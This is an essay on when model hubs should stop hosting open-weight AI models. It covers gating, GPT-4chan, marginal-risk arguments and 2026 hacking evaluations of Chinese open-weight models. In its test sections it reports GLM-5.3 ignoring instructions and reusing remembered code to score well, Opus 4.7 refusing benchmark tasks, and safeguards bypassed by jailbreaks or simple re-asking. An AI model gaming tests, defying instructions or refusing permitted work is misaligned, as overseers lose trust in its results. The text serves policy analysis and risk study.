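# When should a model hub stop hosting open-weight AI models? Capability thresholds and the case for neutral hosting

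## What does a model hub do, and what would it mean for one to be neutral?

A model hub is a platform that stores AI models made by others, such as companies, universities and hobbyists, and distributes them to the public. It supplies the storage, the search page and the download link. Hugging Face, which started in New York in 2016 as a chatbot maker, runs the largest one. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Huang (2026), announced an agreed purchase of the company and put its size at more than 3 million models and 18 million users. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) gave a figure of just over 300,000 models for August 2023.

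Hugging Face's competitors include Alibaba's ModelScope, the best-known Chinese hub. GitHub, which is mainly for source code, also hosts models, as do Google's Kaggle and smaller sites such as Civitai, where most of the traffic is in image generators.

Almost anyone may publish on a model hub. Defenders of neutral hosting want to keep it that way and say a hub should carry any lawful model. Critics say a hub should refuse a model that would seriously help someone planning a biological or cyber attack. A hub physically does less than many people assume, and knowing what it does helps in judging between these positions.

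### Weights, open and closed

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model produces useful output. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and people can use the model only through the developer's service. The best open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones, and the capability lag is the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's ability.

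Open-weight and closed models differ in misuse risk mostly because of safeguards, meaning measures that limit misuse, such as trained refusals, monitoring and user bans. The developer of a closed model can use all of these because every request passes through its servers. When people download an open-weight model and run it themselves, the developer can't monitor or ban them, and they can remove the refusals trained into the weights.

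### From upload to download

Hugging Face's *Sharing*, a guide for developers, explains how to upload a model. The developer opens an account and creates a repository, which is a folder with a version history. She picks a name and a licence, chooses whether the repository is public or private, and drags the files in. Hugging Face recommends but does not require a "model card" that describes the model's performance, limitations and likely biases. The guide includes no step in which Hugging Face's staff approve the upload.

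Downloading is even simpler. Hugging Face's *Downloading models* shows how to download a model with a single typed command, or with a few lines of code if the model works with a supported software library. The files are then stored on the user's disk, so the user can run the model without contacting the hub again.

Many users modify the models they download and upload the results. These derivative models, which include fine-tuned, compressed or otherwise altered copies of a base model, now make up a large part of a hub's activity. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025, describes a new layer of developers who mostly adapt other people's models. Among models created in the last year of the data, the account with the largest share of downloads (16.4%) was lmstudio-community, which republishes other developers' models in compressed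 form. Downloads in the same records were concentrated in a small fraction of models. The 2,875 models that had ever made a weekly top 200 drew about half of all downloads, while about a million of the hub's 1.88 million models had fewer than 200 downloads each and together drew 2.4%.

Four parties take part in all this, and arguments about hosting often blur them:

- The developer trains the model and decides whether to release the weights.
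- The hub stores the weights and hands out copies.
- A hosting company may run the model on its own servers and sell access to people who lack the hardware.
- The user puts the model to work, for good or ill.

One firm can fill several of these roles. Hugging Face, for example, distributes model files but also lets visitors try many models in the browser and lets programs query them through an API. The distinction between roles still matters because each role gives a firm different powers. A company that runs a model receives every request, so it can log or refuse requests and ban users, much as a closed developer can. A hub that only distributes files knows that someone downloaded a model but doesn't see the requests they send to it.

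### What a hub can do, and what it cannot

Gorwa and Veale place a platform's options on a range from soft, such as hiding a model from the home page, to hard, such as deleting it or banning the uploader. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* lists four possible steps for models that the platform's community flags as high risk: lowering the model's visibility in feeds and the trending tab, asking the uploader to switch on gating, asking the uploader to make the model private, and disabling access.

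Gating means that users must identify themselves before they download. How much it achieves depends on the settings. By default, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, users are approved automatically once they agree to share contact details. Gorwa and Veale point out that hubs do not verify those details, and suspect that this sort of gating is partly "friction theatre". Gating was stricter when Meta released its Llama 2 models in 2023, because Hugging Face approved only people whose email addresses were on a list that Meta supplied.

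Hubs also label and scan what they host. On Hugging Face, a "not for all audiences" tag brings up a warning that visitors can click past. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the company scans every file each time an uploader changes a repository, and warns users if it finds something unsafe. The scanner searches for malicious code hidden in the file, so a clean result doesn't show whether the model could write malicious code if asked. The company relies on its users to report everything else. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that anyone can report a repository, and that the report opens a public discussion.

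Once people have downloaded a model, the hub loses most of these powers. It can delete its own copy, but it cannot recall the others, watch what their owners do with them or stop someone from posting one elsewhere. In 2023, for example, Meta gave only researchers access to its first LLaMA model, but people who disliked the restriction soon put the weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central operator. Any case for refusing a model therefore needs a hosting counterfactual, an account of how harm and benefit would change if this hub refused the model and others did not.

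### Neutral hosting and gatekeeping

Neutral hosting means carrying any lawful model without judging how capable or dangerous it is. Gatekeeping means refusing, delaying or restricting a model because of what it can do. Real hubs fall somewhere on a range from one to the other.

The most neutral host Gorwa and Veale found was Shoggoth, a small peer-to-peer system launched in 2023 with no content policy and a design meant to make moderation impossible. No large hub is this neutral. Hugging Face's content policy already banned malware and the promotion of weapons development in 2023, Civitai forbids sexual images of real people, and in 2019 GitHub took down copies of DeepNude, a program that produced fake nude pictures of women. Hubs enforce these rules unevenly. Gorwa and Veale could still find copies of DeepNude on GitHub in the autumn of 2023, and the *Hugging Face* guide from Australia's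 online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, mentions reports of users uploading models that can generate non-consensual sexual material.

Most of these bans are based on what a model depicts, what its maker intended it for, or what the law or a licence forbids, rather than on a measurement of its capabilities. So a hub can ban many models and still be close to neutral about capability.

Discretion also has drawbacks, and defenders of neutrality have a good example. In 2023, Hugging Face took down a model that apparently let users make China's leader, Xi Jinping, sing whatever they liked. Its staff cited the licence of the underlying software, which prohibited "religious and political activities". GitHub had received a request about similar voice models in 2021 and seems to have left many of them up, at least for visitors from Europe. Much of what people made with such models would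 count as ordinary satire in most democracies.

GitHub is also the source of the closest precedent for cyber tools. In 2021 it removed a researcher's code demonstrating flaws that hacking groups were already exploiting in Microsoft's Exchange email software. Security researchers protested because they routinely publish such code once a fix is available, and because Microsoft owns GitHub, which made the removal look self-interested. GitHub then drafted a rule against tools that support ongoing attacks and, after asking for comment, adopted a narrower one aimed at attackers who use GitHub's own servers to deliver malware. Under the final rule, dangerous ability alone was not a reason to remove code.

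### Content and tools

Gorwa and Veale argue that a hub cannot simply moderate models the way social networks moderate posts, because a model contains content and is also an open-ended tool.

A model's content is hard to inspect. Models memorise parts of their training data. Researchers have shown that GPT-J, an open-weight language model from the research group EleutherAI, memorised at least 1% of the data it was trained on. Models can also combine details from separate documents, such as scattered posts about a person, into a biography that no single document contained. A hub usually cannot see the training data, and even if it could, the data would not reveal everything the model might assemble from it. People may discover a problem only after thousands of users have downloaded the model.

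For models considered as tools, Gorwa and Veale distinguish three grounds on which a hub might act. It could act on intended use, judged from the title and model card; on realised misuse, once it learns of some; or on potential use, judged from what the model is able to do. They match these to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability (responsibility regardless of fault), respectively. Intended use is by far the easiest to check. Realised misuse requires monitoring the world outside the platform, and potential use requires foresight and technical evidence that few hubs have the staff to produce; Civitai, for example, reportedly had fewer than ten employees.

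Judging a model by its stated purpose is close to useless for preventing biological and cyber attacks. The model that worries critics is a capable general-purpose one, whose model card describes coding and science and whose developer means no harm. If a hub waits for actual misuse, it acts only after an attack. The remaining option is to judge a model by its potential use, which requires a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which a rule about release or hosting takes effect. Many countries license motorcycles this way. New riders may ride a small machine, but they need a further licence above a set engine power, however careful they are.

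Gorwa and Veale do not propose such a threshold, and they doubt that hubs could or should examine every model for every harm. They suggest that hubs publish templates for "evidence packs", so that outsiders who flag a model know what proof of harmful potential or actual misuse to send.

### The GPT-4chan case

Hugging Face first faced these questions in public in June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, had fine-tuned GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where racist and antisemitic posts are common. He named the result GPT-4chan and used it to run bots on the same board, where they wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days while passing as human. Then he put the weights on Hugging Face. He had contacted the company first, but the gating feature was not ready (The Gradient, 2022).

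Hugging Face had no policy that covered the case. In *Decision to Post*, a thread on the model's page, KCramer asked why Kilcher had let the bot post unfiltered, and others asked why anyone could download the model. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, replied that he thought the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but that the model would stay. He said its card carried clear warnings, the company had switched off the feature that let people try it in the browser, and researchers could learn from it. Commenters objected that the browser feature was the smaller danger, since someone with the weights could automate abuse on a far larger scale. Hugging Face rushed out its gating feature and applied it to the model, but soon disabled access altogether because its staff could find no form of gating that would restrict the model to research.

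By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times. One user had copied the files to GitHub and the weights to the Internet Archive, and posted both links in the thread KCramer had opened.

The removal did not settle much about similar models, either. In *GPT4chan Series Release*, v2ray later announced two new models on Hugging Face, trained on 4chan boards other than /pol/. Featherless, a hosting company, offers to run the larger one on its page *v2ray/GPT4chan-24B* (2025).

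GPT-4chan was a very easy moderation case. Its maker advertised it as horrible, it had already been misused, and a commenter who tried the demo four times got vile or unhinged output three times. All three of Gorwa and Veale's grounds supported the same decision, yet the hub changed its decision twice.

The argument over harm is the part of this dispute that also applies to more dangerous models. Kilcher challenged his critics to name one concrete harm that GPT-4chan made possible and that GPT-J, the older GPT-2 or a plain list of swear words did not. His argument is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Even a dangerous model can add almost no risk if similar ones are already widely available.

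The Gradient replied that GPT-4chan saved a would-be abuser real work, since Kilcher had already trained the model and published code for running it on a server. That is a claim about uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise use. If a novice baker makes a passable loaf from a cookbook and a good one with an expert on the phone, the uplift is the difference in quality between the two loaves, and it would be smaller for a professional. Likewise, someone who could fine-tune GPT-J himself gained little from Kilcher's upload, while a programmer who knew nothing about machine learning may have gained a lot. Kilcher also emphasized that nobody had documented any harm, but this was weak evidence because the model had been public for only a few days. His critics had no measurement of the uplift.

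## Why does the case for neutral hosting depend on what models can do?

Yannic Kilcher defended GPT-4chan by saying it made no harm possible that older tools did not. That is one step in a longer argument for neutral hosting, which runs roughly like this:

1. Open-weight models bring large benefits.
2. They add little harm beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools.
3. Private gatekeepers make mistakes and abuse their power.
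4. So hubs should host any lawful model.

Two hubs presented much of this argument in 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked for comments on open-weight models and how the government should respond to them. GitHub (2024) called open source a public good, said that access to weights lets researchers check and reproduce one another's work, and concluded that the evidence of marginal risk did not justify government restrictions. Hugging Face wrote that the risks of open-weight models are in most cases similar to those of any other software. It also complained that the blocks on closed models are easy to bypass yet can shut out good-faith researchers.

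Neither company fully reached that conclusion. Hugging Face compared models designed for harm, such as harassment, to malware, and said its content policy already covers such models. Both companies were also discussing what the government should forbid, which leaves open what a hub should choose not to host even when the law allows it.

### Which premise changes

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, give the fullest account of the benefits of open-weight models. (One of the paper's 25 authors worked at GitHub and another at Hugging Face, and both companies cited it to NTIA.) A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending private data to anyone. Developers can adapt one to a language its maker neglected. Scientists can repeat an experiment years later, which is difficult with closed models because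 their developers keep retiring them. Few of these people could train a substitute. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 series would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. They add caveats, including that weights reveal little about the training data and that open developers generally lack the user feedback that closed developers collect.

More capable models should bring more of these benefits, so the first premise gets stronger as capability rises. The premise about gatekeepers hardly depends on capability. For example, Hugging Face's decision to take down a model that made Xi Jinping appear to sing would have been no better or worse if the model had been more capable.

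The case for neutral hosting assumes that hosting a model adds little harm, and this is the premise that can become false as models improve. A model that only repeats what is already in a library adds almost no harm, but one that can correct a novice's mistakes throughout a long and dangerous project could add a lot. Someone can therefore accept the argument for one model and reject it for a later one without changing their values.

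If the premise fails, the argument no longer justifies hosting every lawful model. That alone doesn't prove a hub should refuse the model in question. Its benefits may still outweigh the harm, and refusing it may stop nobody if other hosts carry the same files.

### Six steps for estimating added harm

To test the premise, Kapoor and colleagues propose a procedure adapted from threat analysis in computer security. One of their worked examples is using a model to find software flaws automatically.

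1. **Name the threat.** The analyst says who would do what, and with what resources. Here the attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or states.
2. **Estimate the risk without open-weight models.** Attackers already had automated tools. "Fuzzers" feed a program odd inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit is a free toolkit for testing whether one can break into a system.
3. **List the existing defences.** Firms layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything, scan their own code, and pay outsiders who report bugs.
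4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating this work with open-weight models. They also doubted that closed developers would reliably catch it, because defenders make the same requests.
5. **Ask how easily defenders could adapt.** Researchers had already used language models to extend the reach of a popular fuzzer, so defenders stood to gain too.
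6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools and keep investing in them, and that better models will not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

They judged the marginal risk to be low. But when they applied the same steps to fake nude images of real people, they concluded that open-weight image models posed considerable added risk, since users could fine-tune them to depict a particular person and there were already victims. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the procedure and found the analysis incomplete in six.

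Much of the disagreement about hosting concerns the assumptions covered by the sixth step. The low rating for cyberattacks assumed a limit on how capable models would become, so it needs redoing whenever models improve. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that the procedure can't settle a release decision by itself, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks and it misses dangers that nobody has thought of.

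Under a similar test in Hugging Face's submission, a model makes an attack worse if it opens a new route or lowers the cost, and if the attacker could not have built a tailored model. The test treats open weights as riskier than access through a developer's service only if the attacker also needs fine-tuning that the service does not offer, the provider can recognise malicious output automatically, and the safeguards withstand basic tricks. Oddly, this means open-weight models look riskier as the safeguards on closed models improve, even if the open-weight models do not change.

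### NTIA's answer in 2024

NTIA asked its question for a report that President Biden ordered in October 2023. It received 332 comments and published the report the following July. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from closed models, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines, and additional to the risk from open-weight models already in circulation.

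Judged this way, the evidence was too thin either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. NTIA therefore recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not yet restrict them. It believed that no model available in mid-2024 gave more help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than the internet did, and it called the added risk of cyberattacks from those models unclear.

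The agency also said government officials should choose indicators for each risk, set thresholds for them, and consider acting once an indicator crossed its threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. Officials could then keep a model from the public altogether, allow access only through a hosted service, or order platforms to keep the weights off their sites.

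An appendix illustrates the idea with a grid for weapons, based on how much education a person would need to build the weapon with a model's help and how hard the materials are to buy. If the builder needs a relevant doctorate and the suppliers are heavily regulated, the suggested response is to do nothing. If a master's degree is enough and sales of the materials are legally unrestricted, the suggested response is for officials to consider restricting either the models or the materials. If an average person could build the weapon even with heavily regulated suppliers, the only option in the grid is to restrict models.

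NTIA admitted that the evidence officials are waiting for may arrive only after someone has released the weights. Its solution was to test closed models, because open-weight models tend to catch up with them. It called this lag the "policymaking runway", since that is the time officials have to act. The runway may be short. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum for people who work in policy, puts the average lag at roughly three months.

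### Ten small steps

NTIA warned that its method of comparing a model with other systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open-weight model merely because equally unsafe systems exist. This points to the most serious objection to the case for neutrality, which is that each release changes the baseline for measuring the next one's marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review advised by experts from over 30 countries, warns that the increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a large total even if each one seems acceptable.

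Suppose attackers with existing tools cause 100 units of expected harm a year. Ten open-weight models then appear one after another, and each raises the current level by 5%. A hub refuses any model that would add more than 10%.

| Model | Harm after release | Units added | Increase over previous level | Increase over start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 105.0 | 5.0 | 5% | 5% |
| 4th | 121.6 | 5.8 | 5% | 22% |
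| 5th | 127.6 | 6.1 | 5% | 28% |
| 9th | 155.1 | 7.4 | 5% | 55% |
| 10th | 162.9 | 7.8 | 5% | 63% |

The hub accepts all ten models, and harm rises by 63% in total. It would have refused a single model that raised harm by that much. If it had measured the increase from the starting point and set a limit of 25%, it would have refused the fifth model.

Whether 63% is a lot depends on the harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. The same ten steps could be tolerable if they raised the risk of a rare kind of petty fraud, but disastrous if they raised the risk of a pandemic.

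With catastrophic risks, the comparison can also mislead by making a developer look safer when others already create more risk. A comment thread under the LessWrong post *Marginal risk is BS* gives the example of three AI developers who each carry an independent 80% risk. If that risk is of catastrophe, two such developers make it 96% likely, and the third raises the figure to 99.2%. The third developer's marginal risk is only 3.2 percentage points, although that developer alone would have made catastrophe 80% likely.

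In its submission, GitHub asked regulators to use a baseline of this kind, judging open-weight models against other AI models rather than against a world without AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls these the "post-AI" and "pre-AI" baselines and finds that AI developers don't consistently specify which one they use.

### Does the reply work?

A defender of neutral hosting can reply that the baseline moves because people have already downloaded the other nine models by the time the tenth arrives. Refusing the tenth would keep harm at 155 units instead of 163, but no refusal can return it to 100. If the tenth model only matches the ninth, it may add no harm, and refusing it would deprive honest users of it without making anyone safer. Some developers of closed models reason similarly about their own safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*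 (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both reserved the right to relax safeguards if a rival reached the same dangerous capability without comparable protection, reasoning that doing so would add little to the total risk.

This is a good reply for a single model that really adds nothing, but a much weaker defence of a general rule. A hub that adopts the 10% rule in advance is in effect deciding about all ten models, so the harm at stake is 63 units, minus whatever would have happened anyway through other hosts.

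The reply also depends on accurate measurement. If each model adds 8% but tests show 5%, ten releases increase the harm by 116%. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can assess their rivals' models and safeguards this accurately. They also point out that matching a rival leaves total harm unchanged only under certain conditions, such as that harm doesn't grow with the number of users and that people can't do more damage by combining two models with different strengths.

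A dangerous model on a hub may also give a closed developer a reason to lower its own safeguards, a harm that a comparison between open-weight models leaves out. As of October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies considered rivals' models when assessing their own, and Microsoft's policy specifically mentioned "currently available open-weights models."

The objection has limits too. Total harm may not grow, since if defenders cut it by 5% after each release, it would be slightly lower after the ten models than at the start. A fixed baseline also gives silly results for exact copies. A copy of the tenth model would score 63% above the starting point, so a hub with a 25% limit would refuse it even though it adds nothing.

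It seems best to keep both numbers. The fixed baseline shows how much worse things have become, and the moving one shows what a particular refusal could change. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) offers a way to get the first number. It estimates the risk in a world without language models from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then how much the models add. This will probably get harder as the time before language models becomes more distant.

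### Who would change their mind

People who agree about today's models may disagree about next year's, because they hold the same view for different reasons.

Some supporters of open weights base their case on low uplift. GitHub wrote about the evidence available "today" and expected that the US AI Safety Institute and others might later find evidence of harmful capabilities. The Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America, welcomed NTIA's July 2024 report partly because it focused on marginal risk. Hugging Face mostly belongs in this group because it specified when open weights would be the riskier option. If measured uplift became large, these organisations' 2024 arguments would no longer support neutral hosting.

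Other arguments for openness are not about uplift. Kapoor and colleagues object to the power of closed-model developers, who alone decide what counts as acceptable behaviour even as their models increasingly come between people and the information they receive. Open weights let others set different limits. Some of NTIA's commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software. That argument helps a hub resist the government more than it helps an uploader whose model a hub rejects, because the First Amendment restrains the state and a private company may decline to publish. A third argument comes from science. Hugging Face wants people with no ties to a developer to be able to examine its models, and GitHub appeals to the norms of open science.

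Someone who holds these principles absolutely would host a model whatever it could do. Shoggoth, the unmoderated peer-to-peer system, comes close to doing this. But most of those who make these arguments, including Kapoor and colleagues and both hubs, also argue that uplift is low. Because of their principles, they would tolerate more harm before refusing a model, but not an unlimited amount.

Gatekeepers also disagree among themselves. Some want to base restrictions on measurement, as in NTIA's plan for thresholds and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The framework treats the added risk as minimal when a model only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible, and reserves the heaviest testing and monitoring for open-weight releases that surpass the best closed models. It also cautions that a comparison on release day can't establish how much harm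 will follow, because people may later fine-tune the model and weaken its protections.

Others would act before anyone has measured much, because nobody can recall weights once they are released. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparing each open-weight release with the previous one as "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". The Effective Altruism Forum post calls for serious discussion of when developers should withhold weights, citing the loss of safeguards after a download. *Marginal risk is BS* dismisses the concept of marginal risk as an excuse. It compares an AI developer to a laboratory with security so poor that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month.

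The case for precaution is that wrongly hosting a model is harder to undo than wrongly refusing one. A hub can host a refused model later, but once others have downloaded a model, the hub can delete only its own copy. Precaution also delays access for every honest user, possibly for a long time, since no test can prove that a model is harmless. But it does not require refusing weak models. Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous.

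Both kinds of gatekeeper care about capability, but they disagree when tests are inconclusive. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released closed models in 2025, with added safeguards, after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If these models had been open-weight, users could have removed many of those safeguards. A hub that waits for measured uplift would have hosted them, while a precautionary hub would have rejected them.

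## How much do open-weight models now add to cyberattacks?

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of cyberattacks from open-weight models as low, and NTIA called it unclear, but neither had much evidence. Since June 2026, government institutes, security firms and a rival AI developer have tested four Chinese open-weight models on hacking tasks, and the results have changed quickly.

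Nearly all of these tests measure ability, which is what a model can do when a skilled tester gives it a task. Uplift, which is how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do, is harder to measure because it also depends on the user and the user's other tools. A high score therefore suggests added harm only if some attackers had nothing equally good and the model can also break into real targets.

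### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

The Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), tests by the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep put it level with leading US models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government standards agency NIST, placed it a little lower. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its cyber ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

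The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the most detailed results in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses two kinds of test on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model from another Chinese company.

One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI graded them by the experience a human would need. The lowest grade had 18 tasks, for technical people who know little about security, and the highest had eight, for people with ten or more years in the field. Each model got five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

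The other test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and 32 steps from initial access to the final goal. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which left it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the leading model even when it was released.

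AISI concluded from these results that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on the simulated network was longer than that. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks, and because a model may stall either from a lack of hacking skill or from losing track of a long task. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

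The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Low prices matter most to an attacker who wants to try many targets and doesn't mind failing at most of them.

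Safeguards barely interfered with the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in tests by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the benchmark.

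This complicates using a capability lag to measure marginal risk. An ordinary criminal cannot get the strongest closed model with its safeguards off. If closed models refuse to help, an open-weight model six months behind them may still be the best hacking tool available to that person. How often this happens depends on how well the closed models' safeguards hold, and they sometimes fail. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat safeguards across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developers can at least repair the safeguards on those models.

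### What Kimi K3's 32% measures

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to release its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested the model together and published a preliminary assessment on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They switched off the system-level safeguards on the US models they compared it with, to measure each model's full ability.

One of their tests was ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit (code that uses a flaw to attack). The Decoder reports scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading US models.

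ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so Kimi K3's 32.2% is not the share of its attacks that worked. As TechInformed explains, the benchmark grades 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to "arbitrary code execution", where the attacker can run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading US models averaged 20. The model is also given the flaw, so the benchmark doesn't test whether it could have found one.

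On "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The two best closed models had done so in six and seven attempts out of ten.

One success in ten attempts is weak evidence about reliability, because the true success rate could be anywhere between less than 1% and about 45%. At a rate of 10%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, and attempts are cheap to run. But that rate comes from "The Last Ones", which has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Nine failed break-ins at a real company would often attract attention. The designers also built in a route to the goal, which a real network may not have. UK AISI / CAISI suitably limited their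 conclusion to the claim that Kimi K3 can attack small and weakly defended company systems by itself once someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, but Z.ai gave it extra training in finding software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered the model capable enough to justify holding back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. It then released them under the MIT licence, which lets people use and modify the model almost without restriction.

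Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, which lacks the usual cyber safeguards and is offered only to vetted organisations. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws in code and confirm them, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. GLM-5.3 was well behind on ExploitBench, scoring 54.4% against 78.0%. In a timed test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. The extra four hours added 25 tasks for GLM-5.3 and 66 for Mythos 5, which fits AISI's finding that open-weight models fall further behind on long jobs.

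GLM-5.3 was a large improvement over GLM-5.2, which came out only two months earlier. Z.ai's ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 is more than twice the 24.4% that GLM-5.2 got in July, although the two sets of testers may have used different settings. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported. The base model stayed the same, so most of the gain must have come from further training, and an observer who watched only for bigger models would have missed it.

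CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment published on 17 September. Twelve days later, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), in which its staff compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help, and had restricted it to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building such exploits, and the trade journalist Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, summed up their result as near parity. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and none worked on Claude models with safeguards in place.

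Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it benefits if customers and governments see open-weight rivals as dangerous. Evidence from CAISI and the Japanese institute also supports the finding about ability, so that finding doesn't depend on Anthropic's word. The claim about Claude's safeguards depends more on Anthropic's own tests, though SaferAI's trouble with Opus 4.7 provides some independent support.

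The weakness of GLM-5.3's safeguards probably matters less than it appears to from the percentages, because people who run the weights themselves can get around even robust safeguards, as NIST (2026) noted of GLM-5.2. Better refusals would have hindered people who used Z.ai's own service or didn't know how to modify the weights, but they would not have hindered a competent group for long.

In October the security research firm Irregular tried GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, each with several stages that depended on one another. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none and completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models had begun a similar progression with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

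Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs the firm examined, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when Irregular explicitly told it not to. A model that remembers the original program may be able to spot what the tester changed, but an attacker looking for a programmer's own mistake has no clean original to compare with. Closed models also used remembered code, so the problem affects comparisons between models less than absolute scores.

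### Six releases of Firefox

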